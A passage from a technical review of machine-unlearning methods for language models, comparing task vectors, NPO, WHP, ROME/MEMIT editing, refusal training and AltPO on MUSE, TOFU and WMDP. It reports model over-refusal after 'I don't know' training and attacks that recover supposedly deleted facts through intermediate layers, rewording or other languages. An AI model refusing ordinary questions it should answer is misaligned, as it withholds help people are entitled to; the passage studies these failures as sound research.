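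| Retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| Task vector | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5 | 64.7 |
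| WHP | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

Gradient ascent and NPO without any protection destroyed both models within one pass. If each update covered 65,536 tokens, as in the timing tests, one pass took about 12 updates for the news and 17 for the novels. NPO's bounded loss made no visible difference here.

Retain training and the KL penalty failed in different ways on the news. With retain training, the models hardly reproduced the articles but assigned them abnormally low probability. The KL penalty kept more utility and brought verbatim memorization fairly close to the retrained model's, but an attacker could still identify the articles almost as easily as before. A publisher should check both memorization scores, because the model unlearned using NPO with retain training had almost stopped reproducing the articles but still answered questions about them far better than the retrained model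 did.

For a publisher who cares only about copying, WHP was the best method on the novels. It brought the verbatim score close to the retrained model's and reduced utility only slightly, although the unlearned model retained information about the plots. On the news articles, WHP reduced utility by about half.

### What the tables say about two headline findings

According to the abstract, only one of the eight methods avoids severe privacy leakage. Judging by the tables, this must be plain gradient ascent on the news articles. Its leakage score of 5.2 percent is just outside the accepted band of ±5 percent and corresponds to an attacker with an AUC of about 0.49, no better than chance. But the model had no utility left, so the result doesn't help a developer. On the books, no method scored closer to zero than −24.3 percent.

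In its introduction, MUSE says that NPO and task vectors are especially effective at removing memorization but sharply reduce utility. Its tables support this for NPO but not for task vectors. After the task vector was subtracted, the model reproduced the news articles almost as well as before and the books just as well. Its privacy scores did not change. Its utility rose slightly on the news and fell by only 2.2 points on the books.

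The only sign of forgetting was a drop from 59.4 to 52.4 on questions about the novels. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (52.7 to 66.0 before, 45.0 to 59.7 after), so even this drop could be chance. The score on questions about the news went up. These results suggest that task vectors failed on both corpora and kept the model's utility because they changed the model so little.

Task vectors failed again on the same benchmark later in 2024, in tests reported in the paper that proposed SimNPO. Verbatim memorization of the novels stayed at 99.3. On the news, it rose from 58.3 to 77.4, although the method is meant to reduce it, and utility fell by about six points.

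### Why task vectors failed here

One explanation is that the model had already memorized the material. Training updates shrink as the correct token becomes more likely, so a token with a probability of 0.5 produces an update a hundred times larger than one at 0.995. Another ten passes would change little in a model that can already reproduce Harry Potter almost perfectly, so the task vector may contain little about the novels and a good deal of noise. This explanation fits the books better than the news, where a verbatim score of 58.4 left plenty of room for further learning.

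*Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives a related explanation. If the vector is computed from the model being unlearned, the signal from the forget set mixes with everything the model has already learned, so the vector is a noisy and biased estimate of what those data contributed. The paper proposes computing the vector from an earlier checkpoint and subtracting it from the final model. This is possible only if the developer has kept such checkpoints.

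MUSE lists the scaling coefficient as 2⁹, or 512, for both corpora. Multiplying an ordinary fine-tuning change by 512 would normally wreck a model, yet the scores barely moved. Perhaps the fine-tuning hardly changed the weights, but WHP used a copy fine-tuned in the same way, and that copy's predictions differed enough from the original's to have large effects. The coefficient may also have been applied differently than the formula indicates. Until someone resolves this, the MUSE result is weak evidence about what a well-tuned task vector could do to a novel.

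*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the single λ with a separate coefficient for each weight. In the toy model above, coefficients of 2 and 0 would give weights of (−4, 3), lowering the unwanted fact to 0.02 and leaving the retained one at 0.95. On the easiest TOFU task, making a one-billion-parameter model forget 1 percent of the authors, this version had no clear advantage. On harder TOFU tasks, it had higher forget quality and utility than methods that train the model to forget.

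### Later results on the same benchmark

Newer methods do better on the novels than those tested in 2024. In 2026, Tang and Khanna ran five output-based methods on MUSE alongside RMU. The five include UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of unwanted tokens, and PDU, which treats preserving retained knowledge as a constraint. The last row shows SimNPO trained with CLReg added, a loss from Tang and Khanna that separates the model's activations on forget texts from those on retained texts.

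| | Books: verbatim | Books: leakage (%) | Books: utility | News: verbatim | News: leakage (%) | News: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 35.6 | −60 | 59.9 | 24.1 | −88 | 46.6 |
| NPO | 30.7 | −51 | 52.3 | 20.5 | −93 | 45.4 |
| SimNPO | 0.3 | −31 | 60.9 | 24.5 | −91 | 47.8 |
| UNDIAL | 42.4 | −54 | 63.1 | 20.3 | −99 | 36.3 |
| PDU | 0.0 | −36 | 44.5 | 20.2 | −100 | 35.3 |
| SimNPO + CLReg | 0.0 | −21 | 59.9 | 4.0 | +89 | 42.4 |

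SimNPO almost completely stopped the model from reciting the novels and left it with a utility of 60.9, which is real progress on preventing copying. In the original MUSE tests, the methods that reduced verbatim memorization this much left a utility of at most 22.8. In Fan and colleagues' runs later in 2024, SimNPO left a utility of 48.3.

The privacy results have not improved in the same way, and no method in the table falls within the accepted band on either corpus. On the news corpus, adding CLReg moved SimNPO from severe under-unlearning to severe over-unlearning. Tang and Khanna found that GradDiff with CLReg also over-unlearned, and that lowering the weight on CLReg moved GradDiff's leakage score from positive to negative. A suitable setting therefore exists, but developers would need a retrained model to find it, and they don't have one.

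The results of GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on the data to be retained, also depend heavily on the settings. In 2024, it erased the novels but left the model with a utility of 10.7. In 2026, it kept a utility of 59.9 but left a third of the wording recoverable. On the news, its leakage score went from +108 to −88 percent.

### Larger forget sets and successive requests

MUSE also tests how unlearning methods cope with larger removals, which a company with many users would need them to handle. The researchers collected more BBC articles and ran unlearning on four forget sets, from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. Utility fell as the forget set grew. A larger set also means more updates in each pass, so the drop could be due to the number of updates as much as the amount of text.

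The second test concerns deletion requests that arrive at different times. In the paper's example, European data-protection law gives a company 30 days to act. If Alice asks for deletion and Bob asks 31 days later, the company cannot wait to handle both together, so it must remove Bob's data from a model that has already been through unlearning once. The test split the 3.3 million tokens into four equal parts and removed them one after another. Utility dropped markedly as the requests accumulated.

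Both tests covered only gradient ascent, NPO and their protected versions. The paper's introduction also says that task vectors struggle with large and successive removals, but the published curves do not include task vectors. The curves show only utility, so they do not show whether the first batch of articles stayed forgotten while the model was unlearning the fourth.

There is another reason to doubt that task vectors handle successive requests well. According to *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, *Avoiding Copyright Infringement* found that repeated subtraction could become unstable, and addressed this by changing only the weights most relevant to the forget set. The instability is plausible because each subtraction is bounded, but the total can keep growing as requests accumulate. In the toy model, one subtraction with λ at 1 takes 0.3 from the weight behind the retained fact. Ten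 requests that each overlap with that fact to the same degree would take 3.0, lowering the fact's probability from 0.95 to 0.50.

Tang and Khanna repeated the four-request test with SimNPO, and the model lost 37.1 percent of the knowledge it was meant to keep. With CLReg it lost only 3.0 percent, but it also forgot less with each new request, so part of the improvement may come from doing less unlearning.

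Successive requests remain the hardest of the six MUSE criteria for established methods. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) compares seven earlier methods on the news articles, rescaling all six criteria so that 1 is best. All seven scored lowest on successive requests. Gradient ascent with retain training scored 0.55 for large removals and 0.43 for successive ones, and NPO with the KL penalty scored 0.61 and 0.53. RapidUn, a newer method and the strongest of the seven, scored 0.68 and 0.60. Because of the rescaling, these scores cannot be compared directly with those from 2024.

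### Harmful answers

Task vectors were first used on a language model to reduce toxic output, and several researchers have since tried them on more dangerous material. In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) used requests for harmful help, paired with answers that provide it. GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful.

Plain negation was disappointing. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 57 to 35 percent and more than tripled perplexity on ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues therefore changed what the copy learns before the subtraction. Their method, selective knowledge negation (SKU), trains the copy in three ways at once:

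1. It learns the harmful answer to each harmful question.
2. It learns harmful answers that belong to other questions, so that the task vector represents harmful content in general and not just particular pairs.
3. It learns to answer ordinary questions differently from the original model, in the hope that the subtraction will reverse this and protect ordinary answers.

They then subtract the whole change, with λ at 1.

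| Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, questions in the forget set (%) | Harmful answers, new questions (%) | Perplexity, ordinary questions | Similarity to original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 55 | 19.8 | 0.85 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 | 1 | over 1,000 | −2.12 |
| Plain task vector | 35 | 39 | 72.2 | −1.34 |
| SKU | 3 | 3.5 | 24.9 | −1.21 |
| SKU without the mismatched answers | 28.5 | 32 | 22.9 | −1.15 |
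| SKU without the third part | 5.5 | 6 | 30.5 | −1.29 |

Most of the gain came from the mismatched answers. The effect carried over to questions that were not used for unlearning, and the pattern was similar on two other models. The last column shows SKU's weak point, which is that its answers to ordinary questions were almost as far from the original model's as those of the plain task vector. SKU's perplexity suggests that the model still wrote fluently, but perplexity does not measure whether the answers were useful.

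*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) also found that plain negation worked badly on Llama-2-7B, this time for toxic text, although it had worked well on GPT-2. The paper attributes this to components that the toxicity vector shares with the vectors for other tasks. For example, a copy of the model fine-tuned on toxic comments also learns to write short, informal English, and subtracting the vector removes some of that ability. The paper's method compares the toxicity vector with those of seven models fine-tuned on unrelated material, such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only what is unique to toxicity. This reduced toxic output while preserving accuracy on tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

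These experiments measure whether a model gives harmful answers, not whether it has hazardous knowledge. A model may stop answering a question about making a pathogen and still pick the right option on a multiple-choice test. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether users could get around the change with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

No published study appears to have tested plain task-vector negation on WMDP. Li and colleagues compared RMU with three other methods in 2024, none of which was negation. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (June 2026) compares gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, RMU and two newer methods, but not task vectors.

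The method most similar to task-vector negation in the 2024 comparison is selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which also edits the weights without training the model to forget. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for other data. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered biology accuracy only from 65.5 to 55.2 percent, while MMLU fell further, from 58.5 to 41.5.

Task vectors might do better or worse than that. Zephyr had not memorized the WMDP papers, so fine-tuning on them should produce a larger and more informative vector than fine-tuning on Harry Potter did. But the vector would also contain a lot of ordinary biology and scientific English, the same kind of overlap that made negation fail on toxic text.

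### Merging several models

Another approach is to combine several fine-tuning runs, on the assumption that any single run will be badly tuned. *NegMerge* (2024) reports that negation is highly sensitive to the fine-tuning settings, so developers usually fine-tune 10 to 30 copies of a model to find good ones and discard the rest. NegMerge keeps all the copies, computes a task vector from each, and retains only the entries that have the same sign in every vector.

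Suppose three copies of a two-weight model, trained with different settings, give the vectors (0.6, −0.2), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.7, −0.1). The first entry is positive in all three, so NegMerge keeps it. The second entry varies in sign, so NegMerge sets it to zero before the subtraction. The reasoning is that a change in the same direction under every setting probably comes from the forget set, while one that varies in sign is more likely to come from the settings themselves.

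Merging can also combine models after unlearning. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes the entry that placed second among 26 teams in the unlearning task at SemEval, an annual set of language-processing competitions. The team trained one model that forgot too much and another that forgot too little, then merged their weights. On the competition's membership test, an AUC of 0.5 was again ideal, and a low AUC meant over-unlearning.

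| | Task score | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Model that forgot too much | 0.968 | 0.022 |
| Model that forgot too little | 0.659 | 0.818 |
| Merged model | 0.939 | 0.501 |

The merged model kept most of the better task score and almost exactly met the privacy target, which almost no method on MUSE has done. But the team measured these results on its own copy of the data. When the organizers ran the same system on an unreleased dataset, the membership score was worse, possibly because the two datasets differed.

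## Locate-and-edit methods as a way to unlearn

Locate-and-edit methods find the layers that seem to hold a fact and rewrite one weight matrix in each. They change very few of a model's weights, whereas subtracting a task vector can change all of them. Researchers developed these methods to correct outdated facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which rewrites one fact in one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which rewrites many facts across several layers. Both can also replace a fact with a non-answer, which makes them candidates for unlearning.

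### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

The search for the right layers is called causal tracing. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

1. Run the prompt normally and record each layer's activations.
2. Run it again with the subject ("The Eiffel Tower") corrupted, so that the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, restoring one layer's original activation each time, and measure how much of the probability returns.

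If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring the sixth layer brings it back to 0.5, that layer's measured effect is 0.4. Averaged over many prompts, the effect is largest in a band of neighboring layers. In the original ROME experiments, edits worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

Each of these layers has a weight matrix W that turns an input vector, the key k, into an output vector, the value Wk. The key represents the subject, and the value carries information about it. ROME first uses gradient descent to find a new value v\* that makes the model give the new answer. It then adds a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row:

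$$W' = W + u\,a^{\top}, \qquad u = v_* - Wk_*, \qquad a^{\top}k_* = 1$$

Multiplying W′ by the subject's key k\* gives Wk\* + u, which is v\*. The value for any other key k shifts by (aᵀk)u, so if a subject's key has an overlap aᵀk of 0.02, its value shifts by 2 percent of u. ROME keeps these overlaps small by choosing the vector a using statistics on the keys in a large body of text.

MEMIT stacks the keys of all the facts in a matrix K and their new values in V\*. With that notation, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to one layer as

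$$\Delta = (V_* - WK)\,K^{\top}(C + KK^{\top})^{-1}$$

where C summarizes the keys already in use. For a single fact, this is again a rank-one update. It moves the value a fraction q/(1 + q) of the way to its target, where q = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, so a q of 9 gives 90 percent. MEMIT thus accepts a slightly incomplete edit in exchange for disturbing other keys less.

### From replacing a fact to deleting it

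Deleting a fact works the same way as editing one, except that the target output is different. The developer looks for a value that makes the model produce "I don't know", the meaningless word "dummy", or an end-of-text marker, rather than an answer such as "Rome".

An edit works in only one direction. "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits because they start from different subjects. To erase a person, a developer therefore has to find the facts in which the person is the answer as well as those in which the person is the subject.

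An edit can also change other facts about the same person. A language model processes text from left to right, so when a sentence opens with a person's name, the key at the end of the name is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about her birthplace or her employer. The new value therefore affects everything the layer contributes about her, and gradient descent has to find a value that changes only one answer.

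### Deleting one fact at a time

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested deletion on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. In place of sensitive information, they used general facts that the model knew, 587 from the CounterFact dataset and 454 from zsRE. They deleted one fact at a time and used "dummy" as the new answer because it worked better than "I don't know".

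A deletion counted as broken if an attacker could get the original answer into a list of 20 candidates. Some attacks read predictions from the model's intermediate layers, and another sampled answers to reworded questions.

| | ROME, CounterFact | MEMIT, CounterFact | ROME, zsRE | MEMIT, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from intermediate layers, best attack (%) | 38 | 73 | 59 | 89 |
| Recovered by rewording (%) | 29 | 49 | 13 | 29 |
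| Accuracy lost on random facts (points) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy lost on neighboring facts (points) | 3.8 | 1.0 | n/a | n/a |

These results support the claim that a precise edit spares utility, at least for one fact, but not the claim that it deletes the fact. When the answer is a country, an attacker with twenty guesses will often succeed just by listing likely countries, but one of the attacks on ROME succeeded 18 percent of the time with a single guess.

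Patil and colleagues then changed the editing objective to also make the intermediate layers' predictions as uncertain as possible. With this change, attacks on the intermediate layers of models edited with ROME recovered only about 2 percent of the CounterFact facts, but rewording the prompt still recovered 28 percent.

### Many deletions at once

A real deletion request would cover dozens of facts. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether editing methods should serve as standard baselines for unlearning. In separate tests, they deleted 40 real-world facts that the models had learned in pretraining and 20 facts about invented contracts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning.

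They also tested two newer editing methods, AlphaEdit and WISE. AlphaEdit is a version of MEMIT that restricts the update to directions that don't affect a large set of existing keys. WISE stores its edits in a side memory and uses it only for relevant questions. The table gives word overlap with the correct answers, first for the facts to forget (lower is better) and then for the retained facts (higher is better).

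| Forget / retain | Llama-2-7B, real facts | Mistral-7B, real facts | Llama-2-7B, contracts | Mistral-7B, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 / 0.01 | n/a | 0.00 / 0.00 | n/a |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |

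ROME and MEMIT destroyed the models' ability to answer the retained questions. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit and WISE are strong baselines, especially for pretrained knowledge. Their summary score adds the retain figure to 1 minus the forget figure. The conclusion holds for Llama, where AlphaEdit scores 1.61 on real facts, WISE 1.48 and GradDiff 1.32. But on the same facts with Mistral, GradDiff leads with 1.52, against 1.40 for AlphaEdit and 1.08 for WISE. GradDiff also beats both on the contracts. It had the advantage of a retain set, which the editing methods did not use.

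The update formula suggests why deletions may damage a model more than ordinary edits do. Some side effects of ordinary edits should cancel because the edits push different subjects toward different answers, but deletions all push toward the same non-answer. If a retained subject has an overlap of 0.02 with each of 50 deleted ones, all in the same direction, the shifts add up to a full edit. The results in *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models* (2023) fit this account. After ROME edits with a refusal as the target, a LLaMA model gave the refusal to 82.0 percent of the questions it was meant to forget and 82.6 percent of those it was meant to answer.

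The shared target also makes a fix possible. Li, Wang and colleagues joined several questions into one and edited the combined question to a single refusal, so 80 deletions took 16 edits. With this change, ROME scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63 on Llama-2-7B, about the same as AlphaEdit (1.64) and slightly above GradDiff (1.60).

*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) compares edited models with a retrained one, which none of the scores above do. It uses TOFU's 10 percent split, with one edit for each of the 400 questions. ROME with the "dummy" target reached a forget quality of 0.12, which passes the 0.05 threshold, but its utility was 0.15, compared with 0.61 for the reference. Its word overlap on the retained authors was 0.09, so the model had lost its knowledge of them too. With longer targets (a plausible wrong answer or a polite evasion),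 the edited model produced no output for many questions. WISE kept utility at about 0.61 but failed the forgetting test by a wide margin, partly because the software did not apply its edits when the model generated text.

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning on up to 1,000 facts from a CounterFact dataset, using Llama-3.2-3B. Its method also requires the new value to be at right angles to the old one, so that no trace of the old value remains in the edited layer's output.

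| After deleting 1,000 facts | Probability of original answer (%) | Same, question reworded (%) | Accuracy on neighboring facts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 12.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | over 1,000 |
| ROME | 21.9 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 13.1 |

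Methods that removed more of the target knowledge also did more damage to neighboring facts. ZeroUnlearn-GD reduced the model's accuracy on those facts by 40 percent, while perplexity hardly changed. ROME had almost no effect in this comparison, although it severely damaged other models after 40 edits. These opposite failures suggest that the settings were very different, and no one has run both set-ups on the same model.

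The table shows a variant of ZeroUnlearn for large batches. The basic version removes the directions of the old values from the layer's output for every input, not only for the deleted subjects. In a model whose activations have 3,072 dimensions, deleting 50 facts removes at most 50 directions, but deleting 1,000 could remove about a third of all directions.

Handling requests one after another causes a similar decline. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as GPT-J was edited repeatedly with either ROME or MEMIT, accuracy on neighboring facts fell steadily before a sudden collapse. The model also lost some of the earlier edits, about three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT. If a lost edit had erased a fact, that fact could come back.

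### Facts that follow from what remains

An edit targets one association, but a model can often still reach the same fact through others. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that no longer states Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent of his country.

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, measured this with linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. They trained or edited the models on direct questions only, then tested them on reversed questions and questions that need two or three steps. The retained facts concern the same subjects as the deleted ones, so an edit to the subject's key should harm them most. The forgetting scores are 1 minus word overlap, so higher is better in every row.

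| | Llama-3-8B, before | AlphaEdit | NPO | Mistral-7B, before | AlphaEdit | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting, direct question | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Forgetting, reversed question | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Forgetting, several steps | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Retained facts about the same subject | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

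AlphaEdit removed less of the targeted knowledge than NPO in five of the six comparisons and also removed far more of what it was supposed to keep. WISE scored even lower on Mistral's retained facts, at 0.22. NPO's scores on retained facts rose above the starting level, so the measure probably also reflects how a model words its answers. But Dahal and colleagues found that AlphaEdit and WISE removed more than gradient ascent and NPO when the targets were common-sense associations, such as what an object is used for.

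Indirect leakage also occurs with methods other than editing. Qian and colleagues tested six, including NPO, RMU and task vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO cut accuracy by 72 percent on direct questions but by only 27 percent on questions that require reasoning backward from a denied consequence.

Such leakage is not always a failure by the retraining standard, because a model retrained on data that omits a person's nationality might still infer it from her birthplace.

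### Novels and news articles

ROME needs a subject, a relation and an answer, but a memorized page of a novel has no such structure. Each word depends on all the words before it, and most words continue a sentence without stating a fact about anyone. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) accordingly uses passages rather than facts to estimate how much of a book a model has memorized.

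A developer could treat the text before each word as a key and that word as its value, but the Harry Potter forget set in MUSE would then need about 1.1 million edits. Lin and colleagues report that their closed-form method took more than three hours to edit 1,000 facts, and that the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of facts. At that rate, the novels would take over 3,500 hours, and the evidence above suggests that the model would be useless long before the edits were finished.

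Editing might be better suited to removing what a model knows about a book than to removing the book's exact text. Qian and colleagues used a language model to turn the Harry Potter series into subject-relation facts, which could serve as edit requests. They used these facts only to write test questions, and the six methods they tested did not include ROME or MEMIT. No published study appears to have tested either method on MUSE, so their effect on verbatim copying is unknown.

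### Whole domains and hazardous knowledge

To unlearn broader targets, researchers still locate the knowledge first, but then use ordinary training on only the chosen components instead of rewriting them in one step. The value of locating knowledge is disputed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing did not reliably identify the layers where edits work best, contrary to the original argument for ROME.

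In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that causal tracing finds the wrong components because it measures effects on the final answer, which favors the parts that read a fact out over the parts that look it up. They searched for the lookup stage in three models with seven to nine billion parameters, using 1,567 athletes and their sports. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict an athlete's sport from the activations, then chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply.

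They then trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the lookup layers, only the causal-tracing components, or the whole model. The two restricted versions had the same number of trainable weights. On multiple-choice questions, the models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others. After causal-tracing edits, a classifier could still read the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly. Retraining on half of the athletes also brought back up to 63 percent of the forgotten answers about the other half, compared with about 20 percent after lookup edits.

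The advantage nearly vanished when Guo and colleagues tried a broader edit, changing the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf. Most choices of components worked about equally well. Even these edits are much simpler than removing hazardous knowledge, because they involve one relation and a handful of possible answers.

The closest published tests on WMDP use other ways to limit the change to part of the model. RMU trains only a few layers, but its developers did not choose those layers by tracing facts. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* uses a model's unsupported or unstable answers to locate small sets of components to act on, and reports near-chance accuracy on WMDP with less damage to MMLU performance than more aggressive training methods.

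No published study appears to have run ROME or MEMIT on WMDP. Both methods are limited in how many edits they can make. They also need a specific question and answer for each edit, so someone would first have to write out the hazardous knowledge fact by fact. The other unlearning methods can start from a collection of papers on the subject.

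## Training the model to refuse or to give a different answer

ROME and MEMIT have to replace the fact they remove with something else. Another family of methods also supplies a replacement, but uses ordinary fine-tuning to train the model to give it. The replacement may be neutral text, a refusal, an invented fact or what a novice might have written. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU don't specify a replacement answer, which helps explain why models trained with them so often answer with nonsense.

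### Generic text in place of Harry Potter

The first of these methods was a response to copyright concerns. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter novels. They rejected gradient ascent for two reasons. First, after "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is", the next word is "Harry", and penalizing it mainly damages what the model knows about introductions. Second, after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", making "Ron" less likely only makes "Hermione" more likely.

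They instead trained the model to predict, at each point, what a model that had never seen the books would predict. They estimated these generic predictions in two steps.

1. GPT-4 read passages from the books, listed the expressions peculiar to them and proposed neutral substitutes, about 1,500 in all. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". The original model then read the altered passage, and its predictions there served as a first estimate.
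2. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on the books, read the unaltered passage. Any token that this copy scored higher than the first estimate did was probably specific to Harry Potter, so they lowered its score.

With v_t for the scores on the altered passage and v_r for the copy's scores, the second step is

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_t - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_r - v_t)$$

With α set to 5, the method multiplies any increase in a word's score between the altered passage and the copy by 5, then subtracts the result from the first score. Suppose "Ron" scores 7 on the altered passage and 9 in the copy, while "Tom" scores 6 in both. "Ron" falls to −3, "Tom" stays at 6, and the model learns to predict "Tom". The final fine-tuning paired the original text with these new labels and took about one GPU-hour.

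Eldan and Russinovich tested the model on 300 prompts and scored how often the completions showed familiarity with the Harry Potter series. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 points. When asked to complete a sentence about Harry's two best friends, the model now named "a talking cat and a dragon". They also found a few leaks. The model still included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools and showed familiarity with the insult "Mudblood".

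Eldan and Russinovich released their model and invited others to look for further traces of the books. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argued that removing Harry Potter was harder than reported, and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) got facts about the characters out of the model by asking in Russian. Multiple-choice questions exposed even more. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) found that the model still answered 58.6 percent of questions about the series correctly, compared with 66.4 percent before unlearning and 25 percent for guessing. The method had therefore removed only about a fifth of the margin above chance, and had changed how the model continues a sentence much more than its ability to recognize correct answers.

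The MUSE tests used a weaker version of this method, called WHP, which kept only the comparison with a fine-tuned copy and left out the substitute names. When Eldan and Russinovich tried that comparison without the substitutes, it had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends.

"Who's Harry Potter?" expresses doubt that its unlearning method would work on non-fiction. A fantasy series is full of invented names that GPT-4 can list and replace, whereas a textbook mostly expresses ideas in ordinary words.

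### Teaching the model to say "I don't know"

Maini and colleagues tried a simpler replacement for the answers about TOFU's invented authors. They paired each question in the forget set with a refusal drawn at random from 100 variants of "I don't know" and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. Later papers call this method IDK or IdkNLL. IdkDPO, the preference-based version described earlier, uses a refusal as the preferred answer.

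Both versions tend to make the model refuse too much. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* why ordinary retain training does not prevent this. A model that learns to refuse questions about forgotten authors starts refusing questions about retained authors too, because the questions look alike. Retain training protects the probability of the correct answer, but on TOFU the model began refusing most questions even though that probability hardly changed.

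A model can refuse to answer and still score high on the measure, which averages the probability of each token given the correct tokens before it. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. If training lowers only the first token's probability to 0.05, the model will probably start with "I don't know" instead, but the average is still 0.905. This also suggests why training a model to refuse can leave its knowledge intact, since the model needs to change only how it begins its answer.

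Yuan and colleagues therefore added a loss called answer preservation (AP). For a retained question x with correct answer y and a refusal y′, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p(y'|x)}{p(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss is close to zero when the correct answer is far more likely than the refusal, and it grows as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the answer. The combined method is called IDK+AP.

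The experiment measured forgetting on 20 real people and utility on 20 others who were not used in training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had information about all of them. The forgetting score is 1 minus the average match with the true answers, so a refusal counts as forgetting.

| | Forgetting | Utility on other people | TriviaQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.61 | 51.1 | 63.8 |
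| IDK + retain training | 0.82 | 0.00 | 24.8 | 62.5 |
| IdkDPO + retain training | 0.86 | 0.00 | 8.6 | 62.2 |
| IDK+AP | 0.82 | 0.53 | 33.6 | 62.0 |

Without AP, the model became useless for questions about anyone else. Its MMLU score barely fell, because a multiple-choice test gives a model little opportunity to refuse. Even with IDK+AP, the model lost a third of its accuracy on TriviaQA, whose short factual questions resemble those in the forget set.

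IDK+AP also depends on having enough retained data. When Yuan and colleagues used it to unlearn TOFU's fictitious authors 10 percent at a time, the model's utility fell to nearly zero by the time 90 percent had been removed. Adding unrelated instructions to the retain set largely prevented this.

### Plausible false answers

A model retrained without someone's data would often guess instead of refusing. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna et al., 2024) introduces AltPO, which directly trains a model to guess. AltPO prompts the model to write five plausible answers to each forget question with the facts changed. It then applies the DPO loss, with the invented answers as preferred and the true one as rejected, while also training on the retain set.

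For Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 10 percent split, GPT-4o mini was also used to judge whether answers about the forgotten authors were sensible and consistent with the question.

| | Forget quality | Utility | Sensible answers about forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
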